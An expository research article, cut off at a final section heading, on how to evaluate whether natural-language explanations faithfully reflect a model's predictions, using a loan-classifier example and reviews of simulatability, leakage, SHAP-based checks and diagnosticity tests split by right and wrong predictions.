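# Measuring whether natural-language explanations are faithful to a model's predictions, using matched and mismatched cases

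## What it means for an explanation to be faithful to a model

A natural-language explanation is a short text that gives reasons for a machine-learning model's prediction. Language models now write many of these explanations, sometimes about their own answers and sometimes about the output of another system, such as a credit-scoring model. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents what led the model to its prediction. A reader cannot tell this from the text alone, so researchers have devised tests for it. One useful way to run these tests is to separate cases where the model's prediction matches a reference answer (usually the correct one) from cases where it does not.

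Suppose an evaluator runs a lender's classifier on old loan applications with known outcomes. One applicant asked for a fairly large loan, had spent eight months in her job, and left the box for her employer's telephone number blank. The classifier predicts that she will default, which means a rejection under the lender's rules, but she actually repaid in full. It predicts default because the box is blank, since applications without a number had often ended in default in its training data. If the evaluator enters any number, the prediction changes to repayment. A language model then writes an explanation of the rejection, stating that the loan was large for the applicant's income and her employment history was short. Both statements are true and would seem reasonable to a loan officer, but neither fact affected the prediction.

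The classifier in this example is the *target model*, the model whose prediction needs explaining. The language model is the *explainer*. "Repaid" is the *gold label*, the answer recorded as correct in the dataset. Here the target model's prediction differs from the gold label. Many tests add a *simulator*, which is a person or another model that tries to predict the target model's output, with or without the explanation.

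The applicant is hypothetical, but credit researchers have found language models doing much the same. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a default classifier on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and had a small language model describe the main drivers of its predictions. In one case they audited, the text presented three factors as raising the applicant's risk when, according to the scores behind the prediction, they lowered it. That language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, but Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, also found plausible but false statements when they used five models, from small to frontier, to explain rejections in lending, employment and education. Particular values in the applicants' data triggered these statements. Both studies show that fluent explanations can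 misdescribe a prediction, but neither examined wrong rejections separately, so it remains open whether this happens more often when the classifier errs.

### Who explains whom

In a *self-explanation*, the target model and the explainer are the same language model. The model may reason first and then answer (a "chain of thought"), or answer first and then justify the answer. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that reasoning first had no substantial advantage as a guide to the model in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give a general reason to doubt both kinds of explanation: a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without any information about how that process went.

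A separate explainer can instead receive the target model's prediction and write about it. The credit studies work this way, and they supply more than the prediction. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' set-up, the prompt contains the applicant's details, the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three features with the largest SHAP values. SHAP estimates how far each feature pushed one prediction up or down by averaging its contribution over many combinations of features. An evaluator can check the text against the table of SHAP values. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes such a check, in which a second language model extracts the narrative's claims for comparison with the table. The check shows faithfulness to the classifier only if the table is itself faithful. Pratama and Tseng give a reason to be careful about assuming this, and describe a list of such scores as "evidence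 about a model, not a transcript of it". On their classifier, SHAP and a rival method called LIME largely agreed on which ten features mattered most, but did not reliably agree on the order.

The explainer in the loan example had less information. It knew only the application and the decision, so it had to infer how one led to the other.

An evaluation can also withhold the verdict from a separate explainer, which then sees only the input and must infer what the target model predicted. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes a related distinction between "rationalizing" explainers, which write in support of a given label, and "reasoning" explainers, which work from the input alone. The rationalizing explainers scored higher on the paper's measure. In the loan example, a competent explainer without the verdict might conclude that the applicant would repay,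 and then give good reasons for an approval when the model had not approved the loan. A low score can therefore mean that the explainer guessed the prediction wrong or that it gave a wrong account of the reasons for it. This makes a faithfulness score hard to interpret without knowing what the explainer was shown.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a prediction, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to people. The language model's explanation of the loan rejection was plausible but unfaithful. Such explanations can do real harm. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend and assumes that the accompanying explanation describes the model's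 actual reasoning.

Language models are prone to giving explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that the models' training, which includes optimising for human approval, rewards text that sounds like good human reasoning whether or not it describes the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which readers often found self-explanations persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

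An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model, so improved decisions are not a valid test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that explains a text classifier by highlighting random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the classifier only when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve. But none of the highlights reflect how the classifier works. The users benefit only from the correlation between how good the explanation looks and whether the prediction is correct.

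Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this that matter a good deal for wrong predictions. Human judgements of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because a person who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation. Gold labels should play no part either, because an explanation method has to work on incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, and a label shows what the model *should* have done. An evaluator can still use gold labels to sort predictions into right and wrong, provided the score compares the explanation with the target model and not with the label.

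Early work on natural-language explanations broke both rules. Researchers collected explanations from people and scored a model's text by its resemblance to them, most often with BLEU, a measure that counts matching phrases. This method works worst when the model's prediction is wrong, which is when an explanation is most needed. Hase and colleagues explain why. If the gold label is A and the model predicts B, the human explanation still argues for A, because people wrote it to justify the correct answer. A model that also argues for A will earn a higher BLEU score than one that gives its reasons for predicting B. In the loan example, the human reference would explain why the applicant was a good risk, and it would share almost no words with a sentence about the blank telephone box, the only faithful explanation available.

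Agarwal and colleagues note that there is no ground-truth explanation from the model itself to check a given explanation against, so researchers have had to look for something else to compare.

### Simulatability

Researchers have mostly defined faithfulness in terms of the model's behaviour. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that an observer can predict its outputs, and a good explanation should improve those predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe a basic version called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and must state the model's output, "regardless of the true output". For example, if a classifier predicts that a loan applicant will default, a person who answers "repaid" is marked wrong, even if the applicant did repay the loan.

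A weakness of the basic version is that the explanation may give the prediction away (*leakage*). Chen and colleagues avoid this by having readers predict the model's answers to other inputs. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also answer "yes" about penguins, and the evaluator can check. In one of their real examples, GPT-4 answered that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco, but answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there. The explanation was sensible, but it would lead a reader to predict the wrong answer about pork belly. Across their experiments, the share of correct inferences did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, which is good evidence that the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility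 matters in practice.

Simulatability differs from faithfulness. Chen and colleagues treat it as a special case in which the observer must be a person, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) extends this to language models as observers. A printout of a model's weights is perfectly faithful by this account, because the weights determine every output, but it is useless to anyone trying to predict what the model will do next.

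### The self-consistency objection

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise a harder objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argue that nearly all tests based on a model's outputs fail to measure faithfulness. A typical test inserts a few words into the input and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation does not mention those words. The test does not examine the model's weights or internal computations, so in their view it measures *self-consistency*, meaning whether the model's outputs fit together.

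They argue that self-consistency is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A language model could compute its answer and its explanation in different ways, perhaps with different parameters, and the two could still agree on every input anyone has tried. A verdict of "faithful" is therefore provisional, because an edit nobody has tried yet may expose an inconsistency. They compare behavioural testing to a long police interrogation, and think the field needs something closer to a lie detector, which picks up internal signals that a suspect cannot easily suppress.

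Parcalabescu and Frank also ran existing tests on the same eleven models and five tasks, and the results varied widely. On one dataset of sentence pairs, between 1% and 65% of a single Llama 2 model's explanations passed, depending on the test. Tests that all measured one property would presumably agree more closely. They class their own measure as a self-consistency measure too, though one closer to the model's workings. It compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation.

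The argument is about models that explain their own predictions, but it also applies to separate explainers. In the loan example, the language model shares no parameters with the classifier, and even an explanation that fits all of the classifier's outputs so far might do so by chance.

A behavioural test can still show that an explanation is *wrong*. If the evaluator removes the stated reasons for rejection by doubling the applicant's income and adding ten years to her employment, the classifier still predicts default. If the evaluator restores the original figures and fills in the telephone number, the classifier predicts repayment, even though the stated reasons are back in place. These results refute the explanation without anyone examining the classifier's internals. Parcalabescu and Frank's remark about provisional verdicts applies to passes, not failures. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly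 note that a disproof needs a suitable counter-example, while a proof could require checking every possible input. Refutation is less conclusive when the model being explained is itself a language model. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change such a model's output, so a changed answer may reflect sensitivity to wording and have little to do with the stated reasons.

Finding a counter-example to an explanation tells an evaluator little, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can probably find one for any of them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers on related inputs. The study tested 18 language models on 7,000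 pairs of questions, drawn mostly from medical and business data. Five models, some of them also among the 18, predicted the tested models' answers, first without the self-explanations and then with them. The explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in prediction. However, in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to predict the wrong answer.

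It is less clear whether this gain comes from the model accurately reporting its own reasoning. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations still did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That may well be right, but for the GPT-5 family the replacement reduced the gain only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so explanations from other models that gave the same answer provided most of the predictive value.

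Simulators can take a similar shortcut. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models of up to 15 billion parameters to predict a classifier's output on film reviews. The simulators' answers matched the gold label almost every time, whatever explanations the prompt contained, which suggests that they were mostly classifying the reviews themselves. When the target model is right, an account of the model and an argument for the right answer support the same prediction, so an evaluator can tell them apart only on cases where the model is wrong.

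## Scoring a single explanation

To compare right and wrong predictions, an evaluator first needs a score for each explanation. The evaluator can give the explanation to a simulator and see whether it can name the target model's prediction, or compare the explanation with a record of what the target model used. Either method can give an unfaithful explanation a high score, but in different ways.

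### Recovering the prediction

A recovery test uses forward simulation to score explanations. The simulator reads the explanation and chooses among the possible predictions. The *recovery accuracy* is the share of cases in which it chooses the target model's actual prediction. In the loan example, a simulator that reads about a large loan and a short employment history will probably choose "default". The classifier did predict default, so the explanation receives the full score even though neither reason affected the prediction.

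A score's meaning depends on whether the explainer knows the prediction, whether the simulator sees the original input, and whose answer the evaluator treats as correct. In *Translate Policy to Language*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to explain decisions without telling it what they were. The model saw only the context, such as the last few moments of a game, and had to write an analysis from which a reader could work out the decision. Training rewarded each sentence according to how much it raised the estimated probability of the actual decision. Yang and colleagues withheld the decision because an explainer that knew it could have obtained most of the reward by revealing it in one sentence, whatever the other sentences contained. For the final score, GPT-4o read each explanation and tried to infer the decision.

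Three of their benchmarks use this score. SMAC is a set of battles between small teams of units in the video game StarCraft II. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, and they used its professional questions in medicine, law, accounting and psychology. MathQA is a set of math word problems. The last column of the table gives the result for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model they used as an explainer without further training.

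| Benchmark | Answer that counts as correct | Trained explainer | Same, with stated decisions masked | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC | The action a trained policy took | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.455 |
| MMLU | The correct option | 0.772 | 0.754 | 0.707 |
| MathQA | The correct option | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.739 |

Yang and colleagues include the masked scores because the explainer sometimes stated the decision outright. When they blanked out every such statement, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points on SMAC, 1.8 on MMLU and 3.6 on MathQA. GPT-4o could usually still infer the decision from the rest of the text.

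The second column matters more. For SMAC, Yang and colleagues trained a policy (a system that chooses an action in each situation), recorded its play, and hid the last action in each four-step extract. The policy is a real target model, and the explainer gets credit for working out which action it took, even if that action was a poor one.

MMLU and MathQA have no such target model. Yang and colleagues built the training explanations by giving another language model each question with its correct answer, and they also scored the results against correct answers. The score therefore cannot distinguish explaining a model from solving the question. In one example, a patient lost sensation in her thigh after doctors placed a filter in a vein. Before training, the explainer attributed the numbness to the filter. After training, it attributed the numbness to a compressed nerve, the correct answer.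 Yang and colleagues present this as an improved explanation, but it is the diagnosis that improved, and there was no other model's diagnosis to explain. Because the correct answer stands in for the prediction, there are no mismatched cases.

The o3-mini results fit this reading. It fell 31 points short of the trained explainer on SMAC but only 6.5 points short on each of the question sets. A capable model can work out the answer to an exam question without ever having met the target model, but it has no way of knowing the habits of one particular StarCraft policy. (Game records may also simply be less familiar to it than exam questions.)

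Yang and colleagues also asked 45 people to read explanations and say which answer each one led to. That question suits a recovery test, but the study again marked responses against the correct answer. In one sample problem, a shopkeeper gives a 5% discount and makes a 31.1% profit, and the reader must find the profit without the discount. One explanation has faulty algebra and ends with 33.1%. That figure is not among the options, so a careful reader would choose "none of these" and be marked wrong, because the correct answer is 38%. If a target model had answered "none of these", that response would have correctly recovered its answer.

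A recovery score also needs a baseline, which is the score without the explanations. Yang and colleagues don't report one, so it is unclear how much the explanations added. The simulators they used in training saw the question along with the explanation. If GPT-4o did too, it could have answered many of the exam questions without the explanations, as the simulators in Poché and colleagues' film-review study seem to have done. Yang and colleagues' supplementary experiments vary the reward model's noise setting, drop the first stage of training and corrupt some of the rewards. None of them separates the SMAC cases where the policy chose well from those where it didn't, or reports the spread over repeated runs.

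Even on SMAC, recovering the action from an explanation does not confirm the reasons it gives. In one case the policy moved a unit north. The untrained explanation had pointed east, and the trained one correctly pointed north, suggesting that the unit might gain "better cover or better line-of-sight". But the record that the explainer received lists only positions, health, weapon cooldowns and past actions, with nothing about cover. The explainer had learned which way the policy tends to move and added a reason that a soldier might give, and GPT-4o needed only the direction to recover the action. Yang and colleagues describe their result as faithfulness from a "functional and behavioral perspective", which is fair if it means that the text reproduces the policy's output. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) also uses readers' predictions of an agent's next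 action as a measure, so it has the same limit.

### Leakage

Many explainers know the prediction, including any model that answers first and then explains itself. In the simplest form of leakage, such an explainer can state the prediction outright, for example by writing "the model predicted that this applicant would default". A simulator will then name the prediction every time, and recovery accuracy will be 100% even if the explanation contains no true reasons.

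An explanation can leak the prediction without stating it outright. "She is a poor credit risk because her loan is large" leaks as much as an outright statement, and an evaluator could replace everything after "because" with an invented reason without changing the score. Masking removes the explicit verdict but leaves a one-sided argument, which is usually enough to reveal the prediction when only two are possible.

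An explanation that leaks the prediction may still be faithful. "The telephone box was blank, and such applications often ended in default" gives the model's actual reason and also reveals its prediction. The test is flawed because a false reason that revealed the prediction would score just as well. Hase and colleagues correct for this by scoring leaking and non-leaking explanations separately, and tests on altered inputs avoid the problem.

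Leakage can hide a gap between the scores for right and wrong predictions. An explainer that sees the prediction can restate a wrong one as easily as a right one, so both groups score close to 100%. If the prediction is withheld, a gap tends to appear, because an explainer that argues for the correct answer scores lower wherever the target model was wrong. An evaluator can therefore make a gap appear or disappear by changing only what the explainer sees.

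### Checking an explanation against SHAP values

The other approach is to check the explanation against evidence of what the target model used. For classifiers that work on tables of data, the evidence is usually SHAP values, which show how much each feature contributed to the difference between one prediction and the model's average prediction. If the average prediction is a 20% chance of default and the prediction for this applicant is 70%, the SHAP values for her features add up to 50 percentage points. In the loan example, the blank telephone box would account for nearly all of those points.

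*How good is my story?* turns this into an automatic score. The explainer receives the four features with the largest SHAP values, together with each feature's value and its average in the data, and writes about ten sentences. A second language model, GPT-4o, then lists every feature that the text mentions and extracts up to three claims about it:

- its value, such as eight months in the job;
- its sign, meaning whether it pushed the prediction up or down;
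- its rank among the features in order of importance.

A program compares each claim with the table and computes the share that agree, separately for value, sign and rank.

Of the three checks, only the rank check would reliably catch the error in the unfaithful explanation of the loan rejection, because the text puts the loan amount first and the table puts the telephone box first. The explanation would pass the value check, because the applicant did ask for that amount and had spent eight months in her job. It might pass or fail the sign check, since the two features had almost no effect. The checks can also miss omissions, because the program scores only the features that the text mentions. An explanation that described the top feature correctly and ignored the other three would score 100%.

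The extraction step could introduce errors, so the researchers tested it. They shuffled the SHAP values before generating 60 explanations, and the extractor flagged all 60 as wrong. They then ran it on 60 explanations that members of their team had written from correct tables. It flagged eight, and seven of those did contain mistakes or ambiguous wording. The test was small, but it suggests that the extractor is reliable enough for this purpose.

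Across three datasets and four runs, GPT-4o's explanations agreed with the table on 90% to 98% of ranks, about 98% of signs and 96% to 99% of values. Llama 3 70B did about as well on signs and values but got only 82% to 83% of ranks right. The rank score is harsh because swapping two neighbouring features counts as two errors. The human writers scored 94% to 97% on ranks and about 97% on signs, so a perfect score is unrealistic even for careful people.

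He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, use the same three checks both to score explanations and to correct them. Their system passes each error back to the explainer, which rewrites the text. They tried this with five language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on five datasets. In the best case, three rounds of correction cut the number of explanations with errors by 90%. Because the system revised the texts using the same kind of check that scored them, the result shows only that they agree better with the SHAP table.

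Both studies assume that the SHAP table is faithful to the classifier, but there are reasons to doubt this. The rank check depends on the order of the features, and SHAP and LIME ranked the features differently in Pratama and Tseng's study. When two features carry overlapping information, such as loan size and monthly payment, the way SHAP divides credit between them depends partly on how the software fills in missing features.

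SHAP can also fail to show how features combine. Suppose a different classifier predicts default only when the telephone box is blank *and* the loan is large. Half of all applicants leave the box blank, half ask for a large loan, and the two facts are unrelated. A quarter of applicants then meet both conditions, so the average prediction is 25%. For an applicant who meets both, the prediction is 100%, and SHAP assigns each feature half of the 75-point difference, or 37.5 points. The table doesn't show that neither feature matters without the other, so an explanation that each one independently raised the risk would agree with the table but misdescribe the classifier.

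Finally, a SHAP table doesn't show *why* a feature mattered. In *How good is my story?*, the researchers prompt the explainer to suggest reasons, for example that aggressive play is unpopular in football. They treat these suggestions as a matter of plausibility and leave them out of the faithfulness score. That is reasonable, since the table can't be used to check them, but readers may find them the most persuasive part of the explanation.

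SHAP is slow to compute for a large language model, but there are alternatives. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. It measures whether the signals that matter for the answer also matter for the explanation. This partly addresses Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that most tests don't examine the model's internals.

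### Targets with known rules

If an evaluator chooses a target model whose rule is already known, such as a small decision tree, there is no need to estimate what the model used. The tree applies a fixed series of tests, such as whether income is below $110,000, and each result leads to another test or to a prediction. The path through the tree is a complete record of the decision, so the evaluator can check an explanation against it line by line.

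In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) built tasks of this kind from randomly generated decision trees, a logistic regression (a weighted sum with a cut-off) and a hand-made tree for mortgage applications. They trained five language models to imitate each rule. Given the same application, a model could produce either an answer or an explanation. A typical mortgage explanation covered the loan-to-value ratio, income, age and debt, in that order, and then gave the decision.

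The explanations followed the rules very well. On the random trees, when the researchers trained each model on answers and explanations together, 97.5% to 99.5% of explanations ended with the right verdict. But the same models' direct answers were right only 45% to 52% of the time, no better than chance, and matched the explanation's verdict in only 44% to 51% of cases. On the mortgage task, 81% to 87% of direct answers were right, but roughly one explanation in six still ended with a verdict that differed from the model's answer.

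An evaluator who compared these explanations with the known rule would have given them near-perfect scores. But many were plainly wrong as explanations of the models' answers, because the tree followed the rule and the target was a language model that had failed to learn to apply it in a single step. Early work on explanations had the same problem with gold labels. Here the rule generates the correct answers, and the explanation justifies those answers whatever the model predicted. A known rule is a valid reference only if the target model follows it, as when a separate explainer describes the tree itself.

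To fix this mismatch, Cahlik and colleagues had each model first write a very short piece of reasoning, little more than a string of intermediate decisions, and then produce the answer and the explanation from it separately. On the random trees, the answer and explanation now agreed in at least 99.5% of cases, although the answers were right only 72% to 88% of the time. So when the model was wrong, the explanation was almost always wrong in the same way, as a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should be.

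Agreement on the verdict could still hide different steps, so the researchers also compared the intermediate decisions. In one model's output, every such decision in the explanation matched the one in the reasoning, including the mistakes. When they flipped decisions in the reasoning by hand, almost all the changes carried through to both the answer and the explanation. This is stronger evidence than agreement alone, because it shows that the answer and the explanation both depend on the reasoning. However, the models were trained on a narrow task with a fixed format, and ordinary free-form reasoning may not behave the same way.

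### Model checking for policies

Policies that act over many steps are harder to check because the merits of a move depend on what could happen later. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) uses a probabilistic model checker, a program that takes a complete mathematical description of an environment and calculates the exact probability of reaching a goal or a danger. One of the paper's environments is a four-by-four grid with holes, where the agent may slip sideways when it moves.

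For every state *s*, the checker computes *V*(*s*), the highest achievable probability of reaching the goal from there. For every action *a*, it computes *Q*(*s*, *a*), the same probability if the agent takes that action and then acts optimally. The best action is the one with the highest *Q*, and a state with *V*(*s*) = 0 is a dead end. Gross and Spieker use these results to mark a language model's answers to questions such as which action is best, which of two states is safer, and whether every successful route passes through a given state. They favour difficult questions, such as those with one good action among many bad ones. An estimated probability counts as correct only if it equals the computed one.

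They tested three open-weight language models in seven environments. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests, a mid-sized model passed 70%, and a model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing. The marking involves no human judgement or second language model, which is an advantage over most scores for explanations.

The models answered factual questions about the environment, though, and Gross and Spieker did not score explanations of a policy's actual choices. They argue that passing the test is necessary for faithfulness, since any explanation of a policy consists of claims about which actions are good and which states are dangerous. That seems too strong. A badly trained policy might move right in every state. "It always moves right" would then be a faithful explanation, and an explainer could give it without knowing which move was best. An explainer that knew the environment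 perfectly might give a less faithful one by inventing a purpose for a bad move. The test is a good check on explanations that cite an action's merits, but it doesn't show whether those merits influenced the policy. Gross and Spieker note that the checker can also analyse one fixed policy, which would give exact facts about where the policy's choices lead, but not about what in the network produced them.

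### Testing the measures themselves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, present Causal Diagnosticity, a test of which scoring methods can identify a faithful explanation. They make two versions of a language model that give the same answer for different reasons, then check whether a method correctly matches each explanation to its version.

One test question is whether Rihanna is a singer. One version of the model is edited to treat her as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer, so both should now answer "no". "Rihanna is a researcher" is then a faithful explanation for the first version and an unfaithful one for the second. When a measure is applied to the first version, it gets 1 point for scoring the researcher explanation higher than the lawyer explanation, half a point for a tie, and nothing for scoring it lower. The measure's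 *diagnosticity* is its average over all pairs. Random scoring gives 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava mostly made the edits by putting the false fact into the prompt, and they wrote the explanations from templates or with GPT-4o so that each one clearly reflected its edit. They used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given type, and answering questions that need several steps of reasoning. They tested six measures. Simulatability is how much better a smaller language model predicts the answer when given the explanation. CC-SHAP, from Parcalabescu and Frank, is based on contributions from the input. The other four, from Lanham and colleagues, treat the explanation as reasoning that the model reads before it answers. They involve cutting the explanation short ("early answering"), inserting mistakes, paraphrasing it, or replacing it with dots ("filler tokens"),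 and then checking the effect on the answer.

The table gives each measure's diagnosticity on two models, with Qwen 2.5 7B before the slash and Gemma 2 9B after it.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.501 / 0.501 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |
| CC-SHAP, answer first | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
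| CC-SHAP, reasoning first | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |
| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.534 / 0.859 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.561 / 0.810 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.590 / 0.639 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |

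The filler tokens test was the only one to score above 0.5 on every task with both models. Early answering did well on fact-checking but scored below 0.5 on the multi-step questions. On the same task, CC-SHAP scored 0.318 with one model and 0.939 with the other, so its score with one model is a poor guide to its score with another.

Simulatability stayed close to 0.5, which was almost inevitable because both explanations in a pair support the same answer. A simulator will predict "no" whether the explanation says that Rihanna is a researcher or a lawyer, so the two explanations tie, and each tie counts for half a point. The result shows that recovering one prediction cannot distinguish a true reason from a false reason for the same answer, which was also the problem in the loan example. Simulatability may still be useful for finding out whether an explanation conveys the prediction.

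The filler-token score is the model's confidence in its answer with the explanation in place, minus its confidence when dots replace the explanation. If two explanations are compared using the same dots, the subtracted confidence is the same for both, so the explanation that makes the model more confident scores higher. This is usually the one that agrees with the edited fact. The score can rank two explanations, but it gives no threshold above which a single explanation counts as faithful.

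The original version of the filler-token test counts an explanation as faithful if the answer changes when dots replace the text, and as unfaithful otherwise, without using confidence. Scored this way, its diagnosticity on Qwen was between 0.444 and 0.500, no better than chance. Researchers still use yes-or-no scoring. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) keeps it while adopting Zaman and Srivastava's advice to use a single set of three dots, which they found more reliable than a long string. *CASE* (2026) reports the share of answers that change across 500 cases. Such a share may still indicate how heavily a model relies on its written reasoning overall, but Zaman and Srivastava's results give little reason to trust the result for any one explanation.

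Their test assumes that the edits worked, but on the analogy task they often did not. The edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation in each pair than to the other one, but on that task it did so in fewer than half of the pairs. The analogy column, including CC-SHAP's 0.939, therefore deserves little weight. The test also cannot assess any measure that requires the model to write a new explanation after the input changes, and both models were small.

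The tasks also differ in whether the edited model answers correctly. In the fact-checking task, a model that answers "no" about Rihanna is factually wrong. In the counting task, the edits move objects between categories but keep the total correct. Filler tokens and early answering both scored higher on fact-checking than on counting, but the tasks are too different in other ways to attribute this to the wrong answers. Testing that would require comparing right and wrong answers to the same kind of question.

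## Dividing the cases into matched and mismatched

Comparing explanations of right and wrong predictions requires a reference answer, and most studies use the gold label. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, defines a case as a match when the model's prediction *ŷ* equals the gold label *y*, and a mismatch otherwise. Patil used this division to compare the words that DeepSeek-R1, a language model, cited when it explained its correct and incorrect classifications.

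The explainer's own answer can serve as the reference instead. The evaluator gives the explainer the input without the prediction and asks it to answer the question. This answer is the *blind answer*, *b*. A case is matched on the blind answer when *ŷ* = *b* and mismatched otherwise.

Dividing the cases by the gold label shows whether explanations stay faithful when the target model makes a mistake. Dividing them by the explainer's blind answer shows whether explanations stay faithful when that answer differs from the target's, and so whether they describe the target or justify the explainer's own answer.

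Some evaluations allow only one of these divisions. The label division requires a recorded correct answer, which Yang and colleagues' StarCraft data lack, but an evaluator could still ask a language model which action it would choose and divide the cases by its answer. The blind-answer division requires a separate explainer. When a model explains itself, its blind answer is another run of the target. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, so any disagreement between the two runs would be random variation. Studies of self-explanations, including Patil's, therefore have to use the label division.

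### Crossing the two divisions

Suppose a lender's classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 loan applications. A separate explainer's blind answer agrees with the classifier on 830 of those 900 and on 30 of the 100 errors.

| | Blind answer agrees with the target | Blind answer differs from the target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Target wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

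Comparing the predictions with the gold label gives 100 mismatches, and comparing them with the blind answer gives 70 + 70 = 140. Because there are only two possible answers, the explainer must be right whenever it disagrees with a wrong prediction, so it is right on 830 + 70 = 900 cases. The two models are therefore equally accurate, even though they disagree on 140 applicants.

The way the cases are divided can change how faithful an explainer appears. For example, an explainer might never see the prediction and always argue for its own answer, while the simulator picks whichever answer it argues for. Its recovery accuracy on the label mismatches is 30%, even though it has no information about the classifier's errors, because both models happen to make the same mistake in 30 of those cases. On the 140 blind-answer mismatches, its recovery accuracy is zero.

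The most revealing cases are the 70 where the target is wrong and the explainer would have been right. In the other cases, an explanation can score well without accurately describing the target. When both models are right, any competent argument for the correct answer fits the prediction. When both make the same mistake, the explainer's own faulty reasoning supports the prediction, even if the target relied on something else. When only the explainer is wrong, a simulator can ignore the explanation and still name the target's prediction by solving the task. When only the target is wrong, arguing for the explainer's own answer and solving the task both lead to the correct answer, which the target did not predict.

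The applicant with the blank telephone box probably belongs in this last group. If the explainer has seen the prediction, leakage makes recovery accuracy a poor guide to these 70 cases, and the evaluator has to check the stated reasons another way. The blind answers are still useful for identifying the cases where the explainer had to justify a prediction it would not have made itself.

### Assigning cases to groups

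The evaluator first runs the target on every input and stores the predictions. Storing them matters more for a language model than for a conventional classifier, because a language model's answer may change on a second run. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that asking for an explanation may itself influence the prediction. If the explanation is for one run and the evaluator groups the case by another, a faithful explanation can end up in the wrong group and get the wrong score.

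The explainer then answers the same question, with the same options, in a session that contains neither the prediction nor anything derived from it. The session therefore can't include a table of SHAP values, because their signs usually reveal the prediction. The evaluator records the answer, then opens a fresh session, shows the explainer the prediction (if the design calls for that) and asks for the explanation. In a single conversation, the explainer would see its earlier answer and might keep its explanation consistent with it.

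In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) require separate sessions for a similar reason. They asked a model to edit a text so that its classification would flip, then had the same model classify the edited text. If both steps took place in one chat, the model might give the new label only because the earlier request had mentioned it.

The blind question should be about the case ("Will this applicant repay?"), not the target ("What will the classifier predict?"). The wording can affect the answers. Poché and colleagues found that simulators generally agreed less with the classifier when explicitly told to imitate it than when just asked for the class.

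The evaluator should assign each case to a group before anyone scores its explanation. Some blind answers are hard to classify, such as "probably repaid, though the missing telephone number is a concern", and an evaluator who already knows the score may choose the group that gives the result they prefer. Refusals and answers that fit none of the options can form a separate group. The evaluator should record every exclusion, with the reason and the group it came from. If most of an explainer's refusals occur when it disagrees with the prediction, excluding them will remove mostly mismatched cases.

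### Discarding the target's errors

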